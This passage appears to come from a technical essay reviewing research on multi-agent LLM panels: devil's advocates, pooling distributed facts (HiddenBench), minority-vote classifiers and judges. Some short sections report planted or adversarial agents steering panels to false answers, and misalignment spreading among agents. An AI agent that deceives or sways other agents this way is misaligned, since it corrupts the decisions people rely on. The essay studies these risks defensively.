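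Wang and colleagues better isolated the advocate's effect by testing the system with parts removed on the hard MedQA questions, again with GPT-4o. The last two columns cover only intermediate cases.

| Version | Accuracy, all questions | Cases where no agent responded | Accuracy when an agent responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Advocate advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
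| Advocate joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Both, with the tone adjusted | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

The advocate helped more by joining the discussion than by advising the moderator. If the set had 100 questions, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the gain from 36% to 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the five-point difference from adjusting the tone could easily be chance. The moderator rated a different number of cases as intermediate each time, so the last two columns don't compare the same questions. None of the versions replaced the advocate with a plain request to look again, though such a request alone changed many answers in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

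Protecting correct minorities probably explains little of the gain. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 728 of 15,601 audits of medical panels (4.7%), and in 2.6% of those on MedQA. The MedQA questions may have been easier than Wang and colleagues' hard set, but most of the 14-point gain would still have to come from other sources, such as answers that no agent had proposed, extra computation or luck.

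In one example that Wang and colleagues present as a success, the devil's advocate, called the Catfish Agent, argued for the wrong answer. A team was choosing between two drugs, one of which was correct, for a patient with diabetes and kidney disease. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, argued for adding a different drug, and the team adopted its proposal. A second team returned to the correct drug without any challenge from the Catfish Agent, and the moderator chose that drug.

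### When the advocate doesn't know the answer

An advocate that opposes every majority will oppose many correct ones. Suppose it knows nothing about the code, and its objections overturn a pass-or-fail verdict with the same probability t whether the verdict is right or wrong. Its rescue rate and break rate are then both t. If a share w of the majorities is wrong,

change in accuracy = w·t − (1 − w)·t = t(2w − 1).

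Accuracy falls whenever the majority is right more than half the time. With w = 0.2 and t = 0.2, it falls by 12 percentage points. An ignorant advocate can help only if the rest of the panel rejects its bad objections more often than its good ones.

Now suppose the panel can tell them apart to some extent, so that the advocate corrects 30% of wrong decisions (s = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (b = 0.1). It breaks even when w·s = (1 − w)·b, which gives

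break-even share of wrong decisions = b / (s + b) = 25%.

The table applies these invented rates to the actual error rates of Wang and colleagues' panel without an advocate and of the blind votes in Shu's code reviews.

| Decisions that the advocate challenges | Wrong beforehand | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MedQA questions | 64% | 192 | 36 | +15.6 points |
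| Code reviews split four to three | 34.7% | 104 | 65 | +3.9 points |
| All code reviews | 17.8% | 53 | 82 | −2.9 points |
| Unanimous code reviews | 7% | 21 | 93 | −7.2 points |

A devil's advocate that improves accuracy on questions models usually miss could reduce it in everyday work. Wang and colleagues report only the net gain, so for every 100 questions, the advocate could have corrected 14 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 23 and made 9 wrong. In the second case, the advocate would be much riskier on easier questions, where more of the initial answers are already correct.

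A facilitator that sometimes argues for an alternative can help a group even if it doesn't know the right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates by combining facts that different members held. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing how the candidates were rated. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it intervened only when it scored one of these actions above 70 out of 100 for likely helpfulness. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6% of the groups without it.

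Most of the assisted participants saw a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, so we can't tell how much the advocate contributed. The assisted groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, some of the gain may have come from persuading one last member who disagreed.

People may welcome an AI devil's advocate whether or not it improves their decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 12 groups of four discussed business decisions with and without an AI that posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the outcome was 5.89 on a seven-point scale with the AI and 5.31 without it, but the experiment didn't measure accuracy.

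### Telling every agent to stand firm

Adding an instruction takes less compute than adding an agent. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues found that telling agents to be critical of one another barely helped.

Other instructions tell agents when to change their minds. He and colleagues told one of their three models not to change its answer unless it found a genuine logical error in its own reasoning. They told another to require substantive reasoning, not just popularity, and told the third that confident arguments could sometimes sway it. These prompts may partly explain why so many of their debates were still split two to one after two rounds. But each prompt went to a different model, so the study cannot separate the effects of the prompts from those of the models.

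A prompt can also make an agent stubborn without making it more careful. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) used a prompt that told "firm" agents that, like humans, they had confirmation bias and would more readily believe information that supported their views. Such an agent would defend a wrong answer as hard as a right one. Hussain and Nielbo describe a similar trade-off for measures against conformity in general, which make agents more resistant to peers who are wrong but less open to peers who are right.

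### Twelve agents that wouldn't move

If agents never change their answers, a lone dissenter can keep its view but cannot persuade the others. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror in a murder trial gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve copies of a model received the jurors' personalities, biases and key arguments, along with the evidence. They voted every 12 turns, and the discussion ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no changes.

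Ersoz ran the trial 18 times, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Meta's Llama-4-Scout. Seventeen runs ended without a verdict. The agent playing the dissenter raised reasonable doubts in every run, and the other agents cited the same evidence as the film's jurors but rarely changed their votes.

With the standard prompts, jurors changed an average of one vote per run with GPT-4o and two with Llama. Adding an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly and accept sound counterarguments raised Llama's average to six but left GPT-4o's at one. The only acquittal came in one of the Llama runs where the prompts didn't assign jurors a starting vote.

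Ersoz attributes the difference to heavier training on human feedback in GPT-4o. The experiment can't establish that, because it compares two models that differ in many other ways and has only three runs per condition. The prompts may also have caused much of the stubbornness, since a juror assigned a bias and a guilty vote was partly following instructions when it refused to change its vote. The experiment measures persuasion and not accuracy, because nobody knows whether the fictional defendant committed the crime.

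In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents with assigned personas likewise seldom revised their core positions, even after acknowledging other agents' arguments. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that agents given the starting beliefs of real people ended up agreeing more than those people had. A developer has to measure whether the agents on a particular panel change their positions too easily or not at all, because adding a devil's advocate is a poor remedy for agents that won't change their positions.

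### Whether it matters that dissent is sincere

Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a devil's advocate because they can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part. Assigned dissent is also weaker evidence. An ordinary reviewer objects to faulty functions more often than to sound ones, so its objection raises the odds that a function is faulty. An advocate objects to every function, so only the content of its objection, not the fact that it objects, can count as evidence.

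That reasoning doesn't explain the whole effect in humans. Even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument, which made the dissent as informative as a sincere member's, it didn't stimulate better solutions. The remaining difference may come from how people react to role-playing, and language models may not react the same way.

Other agents see only the dissenter's text, and a model can write a fluent case for either side, so they may be unable to tell assigned dissent from sincere dissent unless it is labeled. The label could matter, since Hu and Qu found that attributing the same wrong answer to different sources changed how often models adopted it. A developer can test this by showing reviewers of buggy code the same objection with and without a line saying its author was assigned to object, then comparing how often they find the bug.

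Sincere and assigned dissent can differ in content even when neither is labeled. A reviewer that noticed the rounding error starts from something it found in the code, while an advocate starts from the conclusion that the function is faulty and searches for a reason, so it may invent one if the function is sound. A sincere reviewer can also withdraw its objection when another agent refutes it. If the developer has told an advocate to keep opposing the majority, its persistence isn't evidence that it has a good reply.

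An advocate can sometimes speak for a real dissenter, as the AI relay for junior members did. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a relay in which the AI writes its own counterargument only if nobody has sent it an objection. On a panel of agents, the advocate could start with the objections stored from the blind round. If there are none, using different models is a more promising way to get sincere dissent than assigning more roles. Using different models increased disagreement in Sela's policy simulations.

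### When the persistent minority is wrong or malicious

Any measure that makes a panel listen to a stubborn minority also helps a minority that is mistaken or dishonest. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a single planted agent could lead many others to a false answer.

A biased minority can affect how other agents argue as well as what they conclude. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), persistently biased agents shifted the opinions of agents that started neutral. With Llama 3.2, the shifts were faster and larger than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted. The neutral agents' reasons came to resemble the minority's even where their opinions moved only moderately. A developer who monitors only votes could miss this early sign of influence.

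*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that a few adversarial agents could tip a population from one opinion to another, and that the population stayed there after those agents had gone. In the populations it studied, one randomly chosen agent at a time saw everyone else's opinion and stated its own. The result depended on the model and the question. For example, Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on one pair of opinions where another model's population did.

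In *Misalignment Contagion*, Haider and Vosoughi (2026) ask whether a misaligned minority can shift aligned agents during deliberation. Mansuri and colleagues cite it among studies in which agents answer differently when assured of privacy, so public votes alone may not show how far the minority's influence has spread.

Reminding agents of their original instructions isn't a reliable defence. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents playing repeated three-player games drifted toward antisocial behaviour, and repeating the system prompt often made the drift worse. The study used games rather than factual questions, but the result suggests that a reminder to "stay accurate" may not be enough when another agent keeps posting.

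### Choosing when and how to use an advocate

The five-to-two vote on the median function doesn't need a devil's advocate, because two reviewers have already found the bug and can argue their own case. Unanimous verdicts have no dissenters to challenge them, but they are also where an advocate can do the most harm. If 7% of unanimous verdicts are wrong and the advocate corrects 30% of those, it improves accuracy only if it overturns fewer than about 2.3% of the correct ones.

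A reviewer panel can get close to that by asking the advocate for a failing test instead of an argument. The advocate must supply an input, the expected output and the rule behind that output. Software can then run the function, and the reviewers need only check the expected output. If the advocate can't produce a failing test, the verdict stands. When nobody can check an objection this way, it makes more sense to use the advocate only for groups of decisions that are often wrong.

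The devil's advocate should be an additional agent. In most of Ni and Zou's models, an order to state a given answer nearly erased the traces of the original reasoning, so giving the role to one of the seven reviewers might also displace a correct reading of the code.

The other agents should normally know that the advocate is playing a role, even though sincere dissent worked better than role-played dissent on people. If the developer presents the advocate as an ordinary reviewer, the panel will mistake its assigned objection for one it reached independently. An engineer who later reads the transcript could make the same mistake.

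The devil's advocate also shouldn't vote. An automatic vote to fail would turn every four-to-three decision to pass into a tie, whether or not the function was sound. If the advocate finds a real bug, the reviewers can change their own votes.

The developer should decide in advance when the advocate stops. The Catfish system ended a discussion after two failed challenges, but a second challenge is useful only if it contains something new. Repetition alone can sway models, so an advocate that keeps rephrasing a refuted objection could lead a correct majority to abandon its answer. The advocate should get one objection and one reply, and continue only if it has another test to run.

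## Getting evidence held by one agent in front of the rest

All seven reviewers of the median function read the same code, so any of them could have found the rounding error. On other panels, each agent has often searched different files or read a different part of a long document, so a minority may be right because it has seen evidence the others haven't. In that case, sharing the evidence with the other agents helps much more than telling the minority to stand firm.

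### Three votes to one against the evidence

Suppose four agents must choose between two database systems, Alder and Birch. All four have a briefing with three facts that favour Alder and one that favours Birch. Each has also read a different department's records. Three of the agents each found one more fact in favour of Birch, and the fourth found three more. Every fact counts equally.

| Agent | Facts for Alder | Facts for Birch | Vote |
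|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3, each | 3 | 1 shared + 1 private = 2 | Alder |
| Agent 4 | 3 | 1 shared + 3 private = 4 | Birch |
| All facts together | 3 | 1 shared + 6 private = 7 | Birch |

Alder wins the vote three to one, although seven of the ten facts favour Birch. In a stricter hidden profile, agent 4 would have only one private fact, like the other agents. All four would then vote for Alder, although the pooled facts would still favour Birch by five to three.

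If the agents exchange only verdicts, agent 4 learns that three others disagree with it, but no agent learns the reasons for the disagreement. Agent 4 may then give way, as most lone agents did in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

Exchanging facts works better, but shared facts have an advantage because any of the four agents can bring one up, while only one agent can bring up a private fact. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of mentioning any given fact it holds. A shared fact then has a 59% chance of coming up (1 − 0.8^4), and a private fact has a 20% chance. Counting repeats, the agents make on average 2.4 points for Alder and 2.0 for Birch, so an agent that went by what it heard most often would still choose Alder.

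Even agents that ignore repeats and weigh every fact correctly would usually fail. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each need two new facts before they switch, and at least two of them must switch to give Birch a majority. At these rates, that happens in only 30% of discussions. Agent 4 alone could get all three to switch by stating any two of its three private facts.

### Hidden profiles among people

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. Later research, summarized by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found that human groups tend to mention and repeat what several members already know, which reinforces their initial preferences. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups discussed much more shared than private information and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

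In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that groups whose members started with different preferences solved hidden profiles more often than groups that started out agreeing on a wrong option, even when no member initially favoured the right one. This is probably because people who disagree have more reason to keep talking.

A unanimous blind vote is a poor reason to skip discussion when agents hold different evidence, because in a strict hidden profile we would expect agents to vote unanimously before anyone has shared the decisive facts.

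### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. The shared facts count against North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each agent also has one private fact:

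- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out West City, and the truck and the fire together rule out East Town. No single private fact shows that North Hill is the right choice.

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own. They wrote three more tasks by hand and adapted five from research on people.

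Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents with all the facts chose the right option 80.7% of the time without any discussion. When the facts were split among them, they chose it only 30.1% of the time after discussion. On the three tasks written by hand, the accuracy of people in groups of four rose from 12.5% to 38.5% during a 15-minute chat, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same tasks rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

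Models that did well when given all the facts weren't reliably good at pooling them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at both, scoring 98.1% with all the facts and 67.1% when agents had to pool them. But GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and the GPT-5 models did little better than GPT-4.1-Mini. Stronger reasoning helps an agent draw conclusions from the facts it has, but a hidden profile also requires it to consider what the others may not have said. The best models said when a point was new to them and asked for missing facts, while weaker ones quickly agreed. The gap persists in newer models. In tests by Babu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 95.4% of the tasks with all the facts and 43.1% after a turn-taking discussion.

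Li and colleagues tested different discussion setups with GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks. Accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, although with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance. Telling the agents that they held different facts raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Adding one agent told to dissent improved results with GPT-4.1 but worsened them with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

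Larger groups generally did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. Group size may not be the only cause, because each size had different tasks and larger groups had more private facts to combine. There were only five tasks for each group size above four.

### Sharing facts and using them

A panel can fail because agents don't share their facts or because they don't use the ones they hear. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues tried three changes on 18 of the tasks. In one, each agent's first message included everything it knew. In another, an extra agent acted as secretary and, after each round, summarized what the others had said. In the third, agents spent two rounds exchanging facts before deciding. Each shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option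 might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent posts all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not sharing them. The standard prompt probably contributed, since it asked for only one or two sentences per message and didn't say that the agents had different information.

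A developer shouldn't let agents decide entirely for themselves which facts to share. An agent that already prefers an option may share only the facts that support it, as the reasoning models tested by Mansuri and colleagues tended to do. Requiring agents to list all their facts before any of them states a preference avoids this. Research on people also supports that order, including *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, a study cited by Córdova and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested full disclosure, but not whether it works better before agents state a preference than after.

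### Passing on facts word for word

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) compares several ways of sharing evidence among four copies of Qwen3.8-27B on all 65 HiddenBench tasks. The table gives each method's compute use as the number of agents that could have answered alone with the same number of generated tokens.

| What agents exchange | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 agents |
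| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 agents |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 agents |
| All facts, with free comments | 88.1% | 7.9 agents |
| Only facts, copied word for word | 95.9% | 6.2 agents |

Copying the facts was the most accurate of these methods and used the fewest resources. It did slightly better than agents that had all the facts from the start and the same budget (94.2%). Adding comments made the panel less accurate. In one example, a comment misled even an agent that had every fact, but the same panel found the right answer when its members forwarded only facts.

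The software could reject any forwarded line that wasn't on the task's list of facts. A real panel has no such list, but its software can check that a quoted line appears in the agent's source document. The gain also depends on the evidence being split among the agents. On science questions that every agent could read in full, neither the shared board nor debate did measurably better than a single agent.

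If all the evidence fits in one prompt, a developer can avoid the problem by giving all of it to every agent. Splitting the evidence among agents makes more sense when the documents are too long or the agents have access to different systems.

### Why confidence can't replace the facts

It might seem enough for each agent to report its confidence. In the database example, we can measure confidence as the number of facts for Birch minus the number for Alder. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each report −1 and agent 4 reports +1, which adds up to −2, in favour of Alder. But each agent has included the shared briefing, which favours Alder by two, so the total counts it four times. Subtracting the three extra copies gives

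combined margin = (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1) − 3 × (−2) = +4,

which matches the pooled facts, seven to three. The same correction works for probabilities expressed as log odds (the logarithm of the odds), provided the private observations are independent once the right answer and the shared facts are known.

Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that when facts matter only in combination, agents may need to share the facts themselves, not just their probability estimates. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent gives a 50% chance that they match, whatever it has seen. No formula can recover the answer from those two numbers, but the agents can find it by telling each other the connector types.

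In 60 test cases about whether a product met an order's requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44, while forwarding the specifications to a final agent gave the right answer in all 60. A panel that weights votes by confidence can therefore fail even if every agent reports its confidence perfectly.

When one agent holds too much to send, the others can ask for what they need. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of service decisions and another the error code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code asked first. When the agent with the table instead sent as many rows as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. A more compact format let that agent send whole tables of up to 64 entries, which removed the advantage of asking. Whether asking works also depends on the model, as Gemma-4-E4B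 left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

### Letting a controller direct the discussion

Babu and colleagues use a controller to decide what the discussion needs next. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller measures how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then chooses one of four moves:

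- ask an agent to test the leading option;
- ask the agent that disagrees most to explain why;
- ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact;
- ask the agent that has spoken least for evidence that supports or rules out an option.

With a controller that followed fixed rules, 12 models solved an average of 83% of HiddenBench tasks. They averaged 26% when agents simply took turns, and 70% when every agent had all the facts but didn't discuss them.

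The comparison with taking turns probably exaggerates the controller's effect, because Babu and colleagues' prompts told each agent which facts only it could see and asked it to share relevant evidence. The original HiddenBench prompts did neither. Removing a single move lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points on average. The largest drops came from removing the two requests to quiet agents, while removing the request to explain a disagreement made no difference.

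The full method also checks the controller's choice by trying all four moves in separate copies of the discussion, and rejects the choice if it does much worse than the best alternative. With four agents, this raises each round from one message and four belief reports to four messages and 16 reports, plus the calls that rate the messages. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for this check, but it covers the next move's score on the controller's own measure, not whether the final answer is right. Without the check, the same rules averaged 82% on the same 12 models, though the two averages may not cover the same tasks. A developer could reasonably leave the check out.

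### Facts that disappear during discussion

A fact that one agent shares in the first round may be missing from every agent's final statement. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Deliberative Illusion*, using 710 disputed moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 yes-or-no questions about news articles. GPT-5 split each background text into short facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After every round, a model identified which facts each agent's latest statement still contained.

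For the panel as a whole, the measure compares the facts the agents received with those that at least one agent still stated:

retention = number of facts in both sets / number of facts in either set.

The table shows the share of critical facts retained after three rounds in which every agent read all the others' statements. Before the discussion, it was almost 100%.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News questions |
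|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Most of the fact loss with GPT-4.1 came from agents reading each other's statements. When the agents went through three rounds on the news questions without interacting, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion. General facts also tended to survive better than specific details and conditions.

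A fact counts as lost if it is missing from the latest statements, even if it is still in the transcript, so the results are most relevant to panels that pass only final statements to a judge or human reader. GPT-5 rated what was left in the latest statements as misleading in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news questions.

Wan and colleagues also tested the panel on undisputed moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full text, and the panel got 19.2% of them wrong. Lost facts may explain some of these errors, but the agents' assigned starting positions and partial access to the text may also have contributed.

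Telling agents to be stubborn preserved much more disagreement but hardly any more facts. A minority can therefore keep its vote while the reasons for it disappear from the discussion. A panel that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had 59.8% retention on news questions, close to the average of the three models' separate panels, so mixing them seems to have helped little.

### A shared list of evidence

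Wan and colleagues propose keeping a shared evidence list and tracking caveats explicitly, but they didn't test either. The closest tested methods, such as He and colleagues' facts with comments, put every agent's facts in a common record. Those tests used short, reliable facts, so they don't show how well a list works when sources are long, doubtful or contradictory.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, gives a detailed format for such a list, though for one agent's notebook rather than a panel. Each entry contains a fact, the options it supports or rules out, its date and a note on its source and quality. The agent never deletes an entry. If later evidence overrides a fact, the agent marks it "superseded". For the choice between Alder and Birch, two entries might look like this:

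| Fact | Supports | Source | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch restored a backup in four minutes | Birch | Operations log | The test database was small |
| Three teams reported slow searches on Alder | Birch | Support tickets | All three reports concern the same outage |

Without its caveat, the second entry could look like three independent facts. The developer should store the caveat with the fact, so that an agent summarizing the discussion can't easily keep the fact and drop the caveat.

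The software should collect these entries in the blind round, before agents see one another's preferences, and include the full list in every later prompt and in the final report. A short list adds few tokens. Ten entries of 40 tokens each, read by four agents over three rounds, add 4,800. Long lists can cause mistakes even when they fit in the prompt. In Chu and Shen's largest lookup test, the final agent received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it was allowed to reason at greater length.

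A shared list can also spread false information. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent a false account of the news and told it to argue the opposite position. The false information appeared in 58.9% of the panels' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had identified every false account when given the full article. Each entry should therefore link to the original document, and the software or another agent should check the decisive entries before the panel votes.

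## Deciding when the minority answer should win

After the blind round and any discussion, the seven reviewers may still be split five to two over the median function. The developer then has five main options:

- follow the majority;
- weight the votes by how reliable each agent is;
- overturn the majority if something in the debate suggests that the minority is right;
- settle the question with a check outside the panel, such as running the code;
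- pass the decision to a person or a later process, with the dissent attached.

Most minorities are wrong, so a rule that sometimes sides with them has to be selective enough to rescue more decisions than it breaks.

### A classifier that reads the debate log

*Minority Sentinel* (He et al.) trains a program to decide when the lone dissenter should win, using two-to-one splits from debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each round, the models stated whether they had changed their answer and why. Of the 1,754 questions, 686 (39.1%) ended in a split, and the lone model was right on 25.5% of those.

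The program describes each split with 22 features. Ten cover how the agents argued, such as whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the agents gave at the start. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides without the answer key, scores their reasoning and notes whether the minority found an error. LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The program overturns the majority if this probability exceeds a threshold.

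| Rule for the 686 splits | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Share right | Change in accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o judges the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Difference in reasoning scores only | 7 | 3 | 70.0% | +0.23 points |
| Logistic regression on all features | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.68 points |
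| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |

Minority Sentinel found far fewer correct minorities than the GPT-4o judge, but it improved accuracy because it seldom overturned a correct majority. Most of its gain came from information about how the agents behaved. Removing GPT-4o's eight ratings lowered the gain to 1.43 points, and using only the ten features about the agents' arguments still gave a gain of 1.25 points.

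Some of these features depend on the prompts, so they are weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to stand firm, was the lone model in six of the nine wrongly overturned votes.

### Whether the gain would carry over to new questions

He et al. attribute the outvoted right answers to correlated errors, but the 25.5% figure doesn't show this. On questions with two options, three independent voters who are each right 74.5% of the time would produce the same share. They would also split more often, on 57% of questions.

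Correlation is easier to see in the unanimous votes. On WinoGrande, a two-option test about what a pronoun refers to, the published counts imply that unanimous answers were right about 84% of the time and two-to-one majority answers were right about 86% of the time. If the voters had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right much more often than their split ones.

The number of wrongly overturned votes may also be too high. It includes every case where the minority was wrong, but on a question with more than two options, the majority can be wrong too. Overturning the majority then only replaces one wrong answer with another, so the GPT-4o judge may have lost less than 1.37 points.

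A more serious problem is that the researchers picked the threshold that worked best for each test on the classifier's held-out predictions. The method for producing those predictions was sound, since they trained the classifier on four fifths of the splits at a time and had it predict the remaining fifth.

| Test | Splits | Lone model right | Threshold | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned |
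|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 33 | 42.4% | 0.85 | 5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 47.0% | 0.88 | 3 | 2 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 76 | 21.1% | 0.60 | 11 | 0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 236 | 20.8% | 0.76 | 16 | 7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76 | 27.6% | 0.87 | 3 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 150 | 14.0% | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |

This search can nearly always avoid a loss by choosing a very high threshold, which overturns almost nothing, so it is not very impressive that accuracy rose on all six tests. On WinoGrande, the gain was one more correct answer. Repeating the training with 20 random seeds gave gains of 1.31 to 2.00 points, but every run used the same questions.

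With one threshold for all six tests, the best gain was 1.08 points. That threshold was also chosen after the fact, but any value from 0.61 to 0.95 gave some gain, so the features seem to contain useful information. If the estimated probabilities were accurate, 0.5 would be the best threshold. A higher one was needed, which suggests that the classifier overestimates the minority's chances.

A gain of about one point is a reasonable guess for new questions from the same tests, with the same models and prompts. Results from those tests don't support a guess about code review by seven agents, which can split four to three, five to two or six to one. A developer would need labelled examples of each kind of split, with one set for choosing the threshold and another for measuring the gain.

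### Model judges as arbiters

The GPT-4o judge did badly in this experiment, but other judges have done better. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) found that a strong judge gave debating panels their highest accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The gains shrank on legal and multi-step questions and when the debaters were stronger. A judge that is much stronger than the panel may already know the answer, so a developer should also test the judge's accuracy without the debate.

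A single judge can also do worse than several models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and other models chose among them. On all seven tests, the models picked the right solution by agreement more often than a single model verifier did, by 1.3 to 26.7 percentage points.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the judge less to read. Their system breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that mean the same thing. Where two lines of reasoning diverge, the judge sees the steps they share and the next few steps of each, then chooses the one with the better facts and logic. This can be much easier than judging whole transcripts or solving the problem from scratch.

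Yang and colleagues also trained the judge on cases where the majority was wrong and some agent was right. The judge was up to 5 points more accurate than majority voting and up to 3 points more accurate than an ordinary model judge. However, the minority was right in every training example and the judge could see how many agents supported each side, so it might learn to favour unpopular answers regardless of their merits. Before using such a judge, a developer should test it on cases where the agents disagree and the majority is right.

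### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way to spot a correct minority is to ask voters to predict how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than voters predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

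Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their simplified model, the votes and confidence are the same on both questions, and only the predictions differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
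| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The average prediction for Philadelphia is (2/3) × 86% + (1/3) × 71%, or 81%. Since only 67% vote yes, "no" wins. For Columbia the average prediction is 42%, so "yes" wins. No formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because its inputs would be the same for both.

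The predictions in the table come from Bayes' rule. In the model, everyone knows that 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. Yes voters think there is a two-thirds chance that it is the capital, so they predict (2/3) × 95% + (1/3) × 67%, or 86%. Every prediction lies between 67% and 95%, so with a large crowd, the true answer always gets more votes than predicted.

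This guarantee requires voters to report honestly and to understand how common each answer would be if it were true or false. It also requires enough voters for each answer's share of the votes to be close to its expected value. In a panel of seven, one vote changes the share by 14 percentage points, so chance can easily make an answer look surprisingly popular.

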